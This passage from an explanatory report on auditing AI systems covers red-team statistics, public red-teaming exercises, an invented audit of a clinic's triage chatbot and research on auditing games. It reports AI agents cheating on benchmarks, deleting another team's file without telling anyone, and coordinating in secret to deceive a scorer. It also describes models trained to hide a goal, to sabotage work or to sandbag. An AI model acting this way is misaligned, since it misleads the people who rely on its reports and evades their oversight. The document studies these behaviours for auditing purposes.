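A clean result supports a definite number only when the attempts are a random sample of real use. Suppose the office draws 1,000 questions at random from those claimants actually ask, and caseworkers find no wrong answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^1,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

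(1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

If the failure rate were above about 3 in 1,000, the office would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts. Statisticians estimate this upper bound with the "rule of three": after *n* attempts without a failure, it is about 3/*n*. A rate of 3 in 1,000 would still mean 3,000 wrong answers in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the office would need about three million attempts without a failure.

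This bound holds only if the caseworkers notice every wrong answer and the attempts are independent. If the caseworkers miss half of the wrong answers, the bound doubles to about 6 in 1,000. If the thousand attempts consist of 20 questions, each reworded 50 times, the office may learn little more than it would from 20 attempts, and the bound for 20 clean attempts is 14%.

### Why the attack success rate is not a rate of harm

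Red teams don't sample at random. They look where they expect to find failures, which makes them efficient but distorts the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. The figures below are invented:

| Type of question | Share of red team's attempts | Share of claimants' questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From part-time students | 50% | 2% | 40% |
| In Turkish | 0% | 5% | 50% |
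| All others | 50% | 93% | 0% |

The red team's success rate is 50% × 40%, or 20%. The failure rate in use is 2% × 40% + 5% × 50%, or 3.3%. The red team's figure is about six times the rate in use, even though the team missed the larger of the two problems. If the office corrected the advice for part-time students and ran the same test again, the success rate would fall to zero, but 2.5% of claimants' questions would still get a wrong answer.

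The office can estimate the rate in use by testing every type of question and weighting the results by how often claimants ask each one, as in the second calculation. It needs records of real conversations to set the weights, because testers' guesses about what people ask can be far off, as they were in the STAR exercise.

Weighting doesn't work for deliberate misuse, where the risk depends on how many people attack a system, how persistent they are and what methods they use. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, attackers have a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a single attempt. If every attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, since some requests may fail however often people repeat them, or higher, since attackers learn from their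 mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a high success rate for an elaborate attack may be a poor guide to what most attackers will achieve.

A failure also doesn't always lead to harm. One claimant may check a wrong answer with a caseworker, while another gives up on the benefit. Some harms don't come from any single answer. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) give the example of a school where teachers and students gradually come to rely on a chatbot's judgement instead of their own. They propose combining red teaming with tests in real settings and long-term monitoring, starting from what teachers, families and school leaders want to know. This would come closer to measuring harm than any attack success rate, but the researchers acknowledge that many organisations could not afford it alone.

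### Estimating what two teams missed

The calculation that estimates how many harms users and experts both missed, known as *capture–recapture*, can also give an auditor a rough idea of how many failures remain after two red teams have searched independently. If team A finds 40 failures, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Team B found 12 of the 40 failures that team A found, or 30%, so team B's own 30 failures are probably about 30% of the total, which would be about 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, which leaves about 42. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 12. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total, so about 7 to 70 failures could still be undiscovered.

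That range doesn't allow for the larger problem that the teams may not have searched independently. If both had started from the same published list of attacks, they might have found 24 failures in common instead of 12. The estimated total would then be 50, of which they had found 46. The auditor would conclude that four failures remained instead of 42, although the chatbot was the same. The estimate is also too low when some failures are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones.

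Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one tests mostly in Dutch and the other mostly in Turkish, they may have only two failures in common, and the formula would give a total of 600. An auditor using this formula should therefore give both teams the same scope but let them choose their methods separately.

Software engineers have tried capture–recapture on the defects that reviewers find in documents and code. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. The paper recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. This suggests that an estimate from only two red teams is best treated as a warning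 that failures remain, not as evidence that the search is nearly complete.

Red teams must also decide when two failures are the same. Thirty wordings of a question about part-time study may all expose one fault in the chatbot's instructions. If the auditor counts them as 30 failures, two teams that chose different wordings will appear to have found nothing in common. Grouping failures by cause solves this if someone can identify the cause, which is often harder with a language model than with ordinary software.

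### DEF CON and Singapore

Public exercises show what large numbers of people can find and how much work it takes to sort through the results. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies whose models took part. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the conversations covered 21 topics, including cybersecurity and misinformation.

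Participants who thought they had produced a failure submitted it for judging. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were successful. Depending on what a reader divides that number by, the event can look like a disaster for the models or a modest success:

| Accepted submissions compared with | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 6,384 | 42.3% |
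| Conversations | 17,469 | 15.5% |
| Messages | 164,208 | 1.6% |

The organisers give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts. The two would match if the judges had graded only about 5,950 of the submissions. Either way, the judges rejected more than half of what they graded, so an organisation that invites the public to report failures should budget for checking the reports.

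Some of the accepted failures took more patience than expertise. Bloomberg reported that a student, Kennedy Mays, got a model to state that 9 + 10 = 21, at first as an inside joke and later without qualification. A test with a single arithmetic question per model would have missed this. But people who attend a hacking conference are hardly typical users, and the exercise doesn't show how often a model would mislead someone who wasn't trying to confuse it.

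The organisers of the follow-up challenge changed the goal from finding isolated ways around a model's safeguards to finding major flaws in the model, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account. The new goal makes the results more useful to a developer, who can fix one underlying flaw more easily than hundreds of examples of it.

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a public exercise to look for failures that English-speaking testers would probably miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* points out that no single organisation can test a model in all of the region's languages. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people from nine countries tested four language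 models for biased stereotypes, in English and in regional languages.

A Straits Times article carried by Magzter describes many racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. These results show that the models could produce such answers in each language. A developer who had tested only in English would have had no evidence about the other eight. The results don't show how often users in the region come across such answers, for the same reasons that an attack success rate doesn't.

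The second Singapore challenge was smaller and tested for data leaks, a different failure from the first. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. Testers may be more inventive in their first language, which could explain part of the gap, but a company that serves these countries should fix the weakness whatever its exact size.

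### Standard scenarios

Participants in a public contest choose their own attacks, so one model may look worse than another only because more skilled people attacked it. Gray Swan avoids this in its benchmarks by giving every model the same tasks. One of these benchmarks, published in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary jobs across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

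The results differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A customer can safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated much more than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks. Smaller differences are less certain. The 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost up to Gemini 4 Neon's score.

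Each figure is an average across 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets the same 4% score as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A customer who can avoid one kind of task can safely use the first model, but the second could cheat on any task. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so readers can see which pattern a model follows.

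A good score on one benchmark doesn't carry over to others either. Google's newest models cheat more than OpenAI's, but they were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Standard scenarios are good for comparing models and checking whether a new version is better than the last, but they can reveal only the kinds of cheating their designers thought to include. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and looked for ways to deceive the scorer. A benchmark that ran one agent at a time could not have revealed this coordination.

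Instructions also affect the results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The harshest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. A benchmark with a single set of instructions would have missed both effects.

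Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the same study, models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks under the original instructions, but 26.1% without cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Comparing rates between such studies is risky. Kouremetis contrasts a cheating rate of 37.1% with an earlier finding of 0.3%, but the first is a share of successful runs and the second a share of all logs. As a share of all runs, the 37.1% becomes about 15%, still far more than 0.3%.

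Tests lose their value when developers train models on them, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. This means outsiders can't judge for themselves whether each scenario is fair. Even with private items, a model may recognise that it is being tested, as frontier models often can, and behave better than usual.

An organisation can combine open-ended searching with standard tests. Gray Swan uses its public contests to collect new attacks for its benchmarks, which then show which other models have the same weakness.

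### "Security theater"

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming is that it can reassure people without making anything safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer and colleagues examined exercises at AI companies and surveyed the research literature. They found that exercises differed in their targets, participants, resources and use of the results, and in their purpose, which was often vague. They accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but thought that presenting it as an answer to every possible risk came close to "security theater".

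Their evidence shows that the public learns very little from the words "we red teamed it". It doesn't show that the exercises failed to find or fix problems, which would require following the findings inside the companies. Two later papers support the narrower criticism. Majumdar and colleagues agree that the field has no settled scope or criteria, and add that an exercise is only for show if nobody tracks and fixes the problems it finds. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used collections of test prompts and conversations, each with its own definition of harm. One relies on people's preferences between answers, and another on a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. The same model could therefore look safe on one collection and dangerous on another.

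Defenders of red teaming have three good replies, all of which require work from whoever runs the exercise. The first is that the organisers can disclose its scope. A statement such as "Twelve Dutch speakers spent 40 hours on questions about eligibility and found three kinds of failure" is useful, partly because it lets readers notice that nobody tested the chatbot in Turkish.

Publishing a red team's methods lets another team repeat the search or point out what it missed. Some details could help attackers, but an organisation can withhold the exact wording of a dangerous prompt and still publish its definition of failure, the number of attempts and the grading rules.

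Retesting is the most persuasive reply to a red-team result because it shows whether the exercise changed the system. It shows this only if the testers haven't seen the repair and make new attempts as well as repeating the old ones.

Practice has improved since 2024, at least in what some organisations publish. Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 models, and its data is public. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests, and admits that by "safer than its predecessor" it means that a model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has also begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

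These examples come from organisations that chose to be open, so they can't show what the rest of the industry does. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

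## Combining the three methods in one audit

Auditors who examine assumptions, consult affected people and run a red team in the same audit can save time by using the findings from each method in the others. But the three methods share a budget, and somebody has to decide what to report when the results conflict.

### An invented audit of a clinic's chatbot

Suppose a clinic in an English city uses a chatbot to sort patients by urgency. The chatbot asks about their symptoms, then puts them in the emergency queue, the same-day queue or the routine queue, where the wait is up to two weeks. The clinic hires auditors to test the claim that patients who need care the same day don't end up in the routine queue. A conversation fails if the chatbot puts someone in the routine queue when a nurse who knows all the facts thinks they need care that day.

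| Weeks | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read documents, interview staff, start the register of assumptions | £9,000 |
| 3 | First session with 12 patients | £5,000 |
| 4–5 | First round of red teaming; nurses grade the conversations | £12,000 |
| 6 | Return to the register; second session with the patients | £5,000 |
| 7–8 | Supplier makes repairs; second round of red teaming | £7,000 |
| 9–10 | Trial with 1,000 patients | £11,000 |
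| 11–12 | Write the report and answer the patients' concerns | £6,000 |
| Six months later | Compare the report's predictions with what happened | £3,000 |
| Total | | £58,000 |

About a fifth of the money, £12,000, pays for the second patient session and the second round of red teaming. The auditors can't say in week 1 what either will cover, so a clinic that wanted every task specified in the contract would probably cut both. The findings from each method would then have little chance to influence how the others are used.

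In the first week, the auditors learn that the supplier trained the chatbot on notes from the clinic's old telephone line. Nurses had put callers' words into medical English as they typed the notes. The auditors add the assumption "Patients describe pain in standard English" to the register. They give it a low pedigree score because nobody has compared the notes with callers' own words.

To test the assumption, the auditors need to know how patients describe pain. They recruit and pay 12 patients under a participation protocol and, before showing them the chatbot, ask each to write the message they would send about a frightening pain in the chest. One man writes that he has "come over funny". A woman translates a Punjabi expression and writes that her heart is sinking, which an English reader might take for disappointment. Four people write in standard English but apologise for bothering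 the clinic and say that it's probably nothing, a possibility the auditors hadn't considered.

The red team turns these answers into scenarios. It invents eight patients who need care that day and describes each to the chatbot in five styles, five times per style, which makes 200 conversations:

| Style | Failures out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Textbook English | 1 |
| Textbook English with spelling mistakes | 2 |
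| Local expressions | 5 |
| Expressions translated from another language | 6 |
| Standard English with an apology | 17 |

The auditors were right to doubt the assumption about standard English, but the apologies cause far more failures. The 17 failures involve seven of the eight invented patients, so one odd case can't explain them. Since a failure could kill someone, the auditors tell the clinic the same day, and a nurse starts checking the routine queue by hand.

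The auditors then return to the register. In the transcripts, the chatbot asked patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, and testers playing apologetic patients answered 2 or 3. The chatbot evidently relies on another assumption, that the rating shows how urgent a case is. When the auditors repeat the 17 failed conversations and change only the rating, to 8, the chatbot moves 14 of the patients out of the routine queue.

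At the second session, the patients explain their low ratings. One saves a rating of 10 for childbirth, and another fears that a high number will bring an ambulance she doesn't need. They suggest asking what the pain stops people from doing, such as climbing stairs. The supplier adds four such questions and gives the rating less weight. New testers write 40 fresh apologetic conversations, and the system fails in only three.

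Auditors using only the assumption register might have tested dialect, found a modest problem and stopped. The patients knew that they played down their pain, but not that the number they gave for it affected the chatbot's response. This invented example shows how such exchanges can work, but not how often they help in real audits.

### When the methods disagree

The repair lengthens the conversation from 12 questions to 16. The red team recommends it, but eight of the 12 patients oppose it. They think people in pain will give up halfway, and someone who gives up isn't in any queue. The red team could not have noticed this, because its testers are paid to finish the conversation.

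The auditors look for a measure that both sides care about, because averaging the two opinions would be meaningless. They settle on the number of people who need care that day but don't get it, whether they gave up or joined the wrong queue. For two weeks, the clinic randomly assigns patients to one of the two versions. A nurse phones everyone who gives up or lands in the routine queue, both to protect them and to find out who needed care that day.

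| | 12 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 500 | 500 |
| Gave up | 45 | 65 |
| Needed care that day but joined the routine queue | 9 | 3 |
| Needed care that day but gave up | 4 | 8 |
| Total who needed care that day and missed it | 13 | 11 |

Fewer urgent patients joined the wrong queue, as the red team expected, and more people gave up, as the patients expected. The difference between 13 and 11 could easily be chance. The report gives both findings and the clinic's decision in one entry:

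| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Red team | The new questions cut failures among apologetic patients from 17 in 40 to 3 in 40. |
| Patients | Eight of 12 oppose the new questions because people will give up. |
| Trial | Both effects appeared. The totals do not show which version is safer. |
| Clinic's decision | Keep the new questions. A nurse will phone everyone who gives up. |
| Dissent | Two patients still object, because some people don't answer calls from unknown numbers. |
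| Reason to reconsider | Nurses fail to reach more than one in five of the people who give up. |

If everyone answers the phone, the longer version leaves three of the 500 patients in the wrong queue, while the shorter one leaves nine. The auditors could point this out, but they had agreed in week 1 that the clinic's medical director would make such decisions and that patients could publish their objections alongside each decision. Without that agreement, whoever wrote the final draft would have made this decision.

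### Four real frameworks

Four recent frameworks cover parts of this process, and researchers have tried three of them on real systems.

Kim and colleagues developed a third-party assurance framework at Carnegie Mellon University that relies mainly on interviews and documents. Assessors question everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. They then give each stage of the system's life two ratings, one for how the team worked and one for the result, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

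The researchers tried it on two systems. At a large company, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents. Managers had pushed for the tool to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted the staff meant to use it, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The company had already abandoned the tool, so the assessment came too late to help. At a public agency, seven people discussed a tool for allocating housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how it affected people later but had no way to find out.

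An auditor who only tested the two models would probably have missed both problems. But the researchers interviewed nobody who needed housing and collected no data on how well either system performed, so the trials barely tested the half of the framework that rates results. One user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions "at all". That is a good reason to ask patients for a sample message instead of their views on how the developers formulated the problem.

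*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes the Impact-AI method for auditing projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. Auditors ask the project's organisational and technical leads 218 questions over four interviews, then rate the answers on 32 criteria. They interview users or affected people only when they consider it necessary. The researchers tested the method on a project at their own institute. When they wrote the paper, they had used it for two audits and planned to apply it to 15 projects. So far they have reported lessons about the method, such as the need to adapt some questions even for projects with similar aims, but have not reported what was wrong with the projects. The clinic's supplier could have answered all 218 questions honestly without knowing that patients understate their pain. Züger and colleagues hope to add experiments on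 models and data, which might catch such a problem.

CIRCLE, the framework from Schwartz and colleagues, comes closest to the clinic audit in design. It has six stages, and each produces a document that the next one starts from. In the paper's hypothetical school example, evaluators turn a vague worry that teachers rely too much on a chatbot into something they can count, such as how often teachers review the quizzes it writes. Evaluators also recruit people who don't use the system and record every departure from the plan. The clinic's auditors would have benefited from both practices, since their trial included no patients who avoid the chatbot. The paper reports no test of CIRCLE on a real system.

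The US standards institute NIST has gone furthest in practice. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals around people's diets, or plan trips. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with red teams, and with people who used them for ordinary purposes, which it calls field testing. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

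| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because they did different tasks. But each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. The meal planner would have scored 3.39 on red teaming alone, little more than half its overall score.

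In these examples, the overall score is the highest of the three. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16 and partly hidden its poor result. However, using the highest score means one unreliable test can determine the whole result. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

The pilot had other weaknesses. NIST waited until after the testing to choose which of the annotators' and testers' answers would count towards the score, though it may do this in advance next time. Annotators also found some conversations hard to judge, and in 111 of 741 cases they initially couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

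NIST also ran a two-day red-teaming exercise under the same programme in October 2024. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail, and that the results had never been published. Other auditors can't turn failures into new assumptions or questions if they never hear about them.

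### Testing the audit itself

None of these trials shows how many faults the auditors missed. One way to find out is to plant a fault. The clinic's supplier could make a copy of the chatbot that ignores any mention of blood-thinning drugs, then give the auditors both versions without saying which is which. The unaltered version is needed to check for false alarms, since auditors who condemn every system would also catch every planted fault.

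Anthropic ran such a test, known as an auditing game, in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams of people investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models gave higher scores to answers that recommended films. The developers then trained the model to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it did so. It might answer a question about photosynthesis correctly and then recommend a documentary.

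Anthropic's researchers considered the game useful for judging audit techniques, and methods from it influenced the company's later audits of its own products. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained it to resist questioning, both techniques failed almost completely. So an audit method that finds a planted fault in one model may miss nearly the same fault in another.

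Experiments with human auditors are also difficult. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors differ in skill, can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and are too few for reliable statistics. AI auditors avoid the last two problems. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four ways each, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times and made ten guesses per investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so these figures don't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

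A smaller test did include control models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by coin toss once in 32 attempts on average.

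The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intentions, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised its findings. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who combines methods risks losing evidence in the same way on a larger scale, and should report the worst individual results alongside any average.

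This test was easy because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide. Models that hide are harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports mixed success with ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

Another check is to have two teams audit the same system. They need the same written claim, or they may disagree without either having made a mistake. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarm rate differed between Black and white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. ProPublica and the developer were applying different definitions of fairness to the same data. Two teams testing the clinic's claim would be less likely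 to disagree for this reason, and if they found different failures, capture–recapture could roughly estimate how many both had missed. A second team is expensive, so the clinic might duplicate only the first round of red teaming.

Auditors can also make predictions and later compare them with what happened. In the clinic's trial, three of the 500 patients who got the longer version needed urgent care but joined the routine queue. If 500 patients a week use that version, about 13,000 will use it in six months, and about 78 of them will join the wrong queue. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, its 95% range runs from 16 to 228. If the actual number were 400, the clinic would know that the audit had made the chatbot look too safe.

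Complaints will undercount the patients who were put in the wrong queue, because many never find out. The clinic would need to phone a random sample of routine patients, as the nurses did during the trial. A low number could also mean that the clinic had fixed something in the meantime, so it should keep a record of every change.

### Audit cards

Readers of an audit need to know its weaknesses as well as the system's. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary in which auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. It also covers who did the audit, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, whether they had conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. The clinic's card might look like this:

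| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Two specialists in health software; neither is a doctor or nurse |
| What | Whether urgent patients end up in the routine queue; nothing else |
| How | Register of assumptions, two sessions with 12 patients, 257 red-team conversations, trial with 1,000 patients |
| Access and resources | Chat window, training notes and staff, but not the model's internals; 12 weeks and £58,000 |
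| Integrity | The clinic chose and paid the auditors; the supplier could correct facts but not conclusions |
| Review | An outside doctor read the draft; patients' objections are attached |
| Assumptions | Nurses judged urgency correctly by phone; the two trial weeks were typical |
| Limitations | Adults only; conversations in English only |
| Out of date when | The supplier changes the model or the questions, or the clinic lets children use the chatbot |

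Auditors are most likely to forget the last entry. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, and none described what would make its findings obsolete. Eighteen mentioned limitations and 12 mentioned assumptions, but none covered its assumptions thoroughly. Only seven described the auditors' access or resources.

These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that openly explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. Filling in a card also takes time a small team might prefer to spend on testing, and a dishonest auditor can fill it in falsely. The proposal includes no test of whether readers judge audits better with a card. Even so, the clinic's card would take perhaps a day to write, and it would stop another clinic from relying on the audit for patients who write in Polish.

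### The case against combining

The simplest objection to a combined audit is its cost. For £58,000, the clinic could have paid for almost five rounds of red teaming like the first, or for basic checks on a dozen other programs. Practitioners who discussed the assurance framework with Kim and colleagues suggested emphasising its use for high-risk systems. That seems right for combined audits in general. They are worth doing for a chatbot that can put a patient having a heart attack in the routine queue, but probably not for a program that reminds patients of appointments.

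Adding methods can also make results worse. In one version of the AuditBench experiment, the AI agent could read summaries of another automated auditor's tests as well as chat with the model, but it had no more room for its own work. Its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The summaries helped it identify models that deferred too much to users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 investigations, but its successes with a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a good tool may not help: the agent may hardly use it, may fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or may not work out what the evidence means. Human auditors may cope better, but their hours are also limited, and reading a long register leaves less time for talking to patients.

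A combined audit can also end without a clear conclusion. A medical director who wants to know whether to keep the chatbot may get 40 assumptions, 25 concerns and a log of failures. The clinic's auditors avoided this by testing a single claim, but that limited the audit's scope. A patient who worried about who reads the messages would have got a written answer but no investigation.

Supporters of fixed criteria would also object that nobody could compare this report with another clinic's, and this objection is harder to answer. Züger and colleagues argue that audits remain comparable if most questions and all the criteria stay the same, but two audits without published results can't show that. Clinics could share a fixed core, such as 200 conversations graded in the same way, and investigate local problems separately. A regulator could require the core from every clinic and pay for combined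 audits at a few. Those audits would provide new conversations to replace any that suppliers had trained their chatbots on.

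## Who pays for the audit, what auditors may see and who must act

The auditors of the imaginary clinic could read the chatbot's training notes and interview staff, and they knew from the first week who would decide what to do about their findings. Few real auditors have these advantages. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with selected work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and governments. They argue that an audit's success depends less on the details of how auditors test a system than on the audit's target and goals, and on the auditors' relations with the company and the people affected.

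That is plausible, but auditors working under good conditions can still miss a fault if their test is bad. Outside reviewers of the health-cost software missed its fault because they used the wrong measure.

### Who pays

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Early access, so repairs are cheap | The client chooses the auditor, narrows the scope or hides the report |
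| A regulator | It may be able to demand evidence and impose fines | It may check only whether the company followed procedures |
| Whoever funds the system | It can refuse to pay for a system that nobody has audited | It may also prefer to keep bad news private |
| Nobody with a stake in the system | The auditor chooses the target and can publish | The company can refuse access or ignore the result |

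HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessment tools and set the audit's scope itself. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but according to Birhane and colleagues it did so only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

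There is still a good case for internal audits, because an organisation's own auditors can find a fault before it hurts anyone, as Amsterdam's did with the first version of Smart Check. Outsiders usually have to wait until a system is in use. But internal auditors may fail to persuade their colleagues, and their employer can censor or punish them. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) thinks the value of an internal audit depends on the auditing unit's power and independence, and would call a product team's tests of its own work an "evaluation" rather than an audit. Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation Humane Intelligence runs outside tests, objects in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

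Regulators have powers that other auditors lack. The UK's data protection regulator, for instance, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. But Birhane and colleagues found that regulators' audits tend to examine procedures. If regulators had audited the health-cost software this way, they might have confirmed that the manufacturer handled patients' records properly, but they might not have checked what the software predicted.

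Unpaid outside auditors, such as Obermeyer and colleagues in the health-cost case, have the most freedom but the least protection. Companies can attack their methods, retaliate against them, or not reply.

Several proposals would stop auditors' income from depending on their clients' goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose, but this overlooks government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. A clearinghouse would stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors with more work, but its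 managers would influence which questions get audited.

### Is the shortage of audits a shortage of money?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published second- and third-party audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade, or roughly 10 to 15 under the strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a 2024 government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance.

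Their explanation is that people learn to audit when somebody pays for audits, and nobody in these regions is required to pay for them. No major funder of important AI systems there requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Audits did happen where a funder took an interest. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, and Germany's development agency GIZ supported 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. One assessment, of a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda, recommended making farmers' records anonymous before releasing any data, which is easy to do early but impossible after release.

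Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for an auditing organisation that would benefit from such funding, and some of their own evidence points to other obstacles. They completed two further audits for Latin American institutions, one of the child-welfare model and one of software that matches job seekers to vacancies, but neither report was published. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access. More money would probably have led to more audits, but it would not have got those two reports published or given Amnesty access to the Telangana system. A funder could address all three problems in one contract by paying for the audit, requiring access and setting a publication date before anyone knows the result.

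### What each method needs to see

The three levels of access help the three methods in different ways:

| | Outputs only | Documents and staff | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining assumptions | Can show that a score changes with the file format, but not why the developer chose the target | Can reveal the target, the source of the data and the options the developer rejected | Can help show what the model relies on, but not whether a proxy is a good one |
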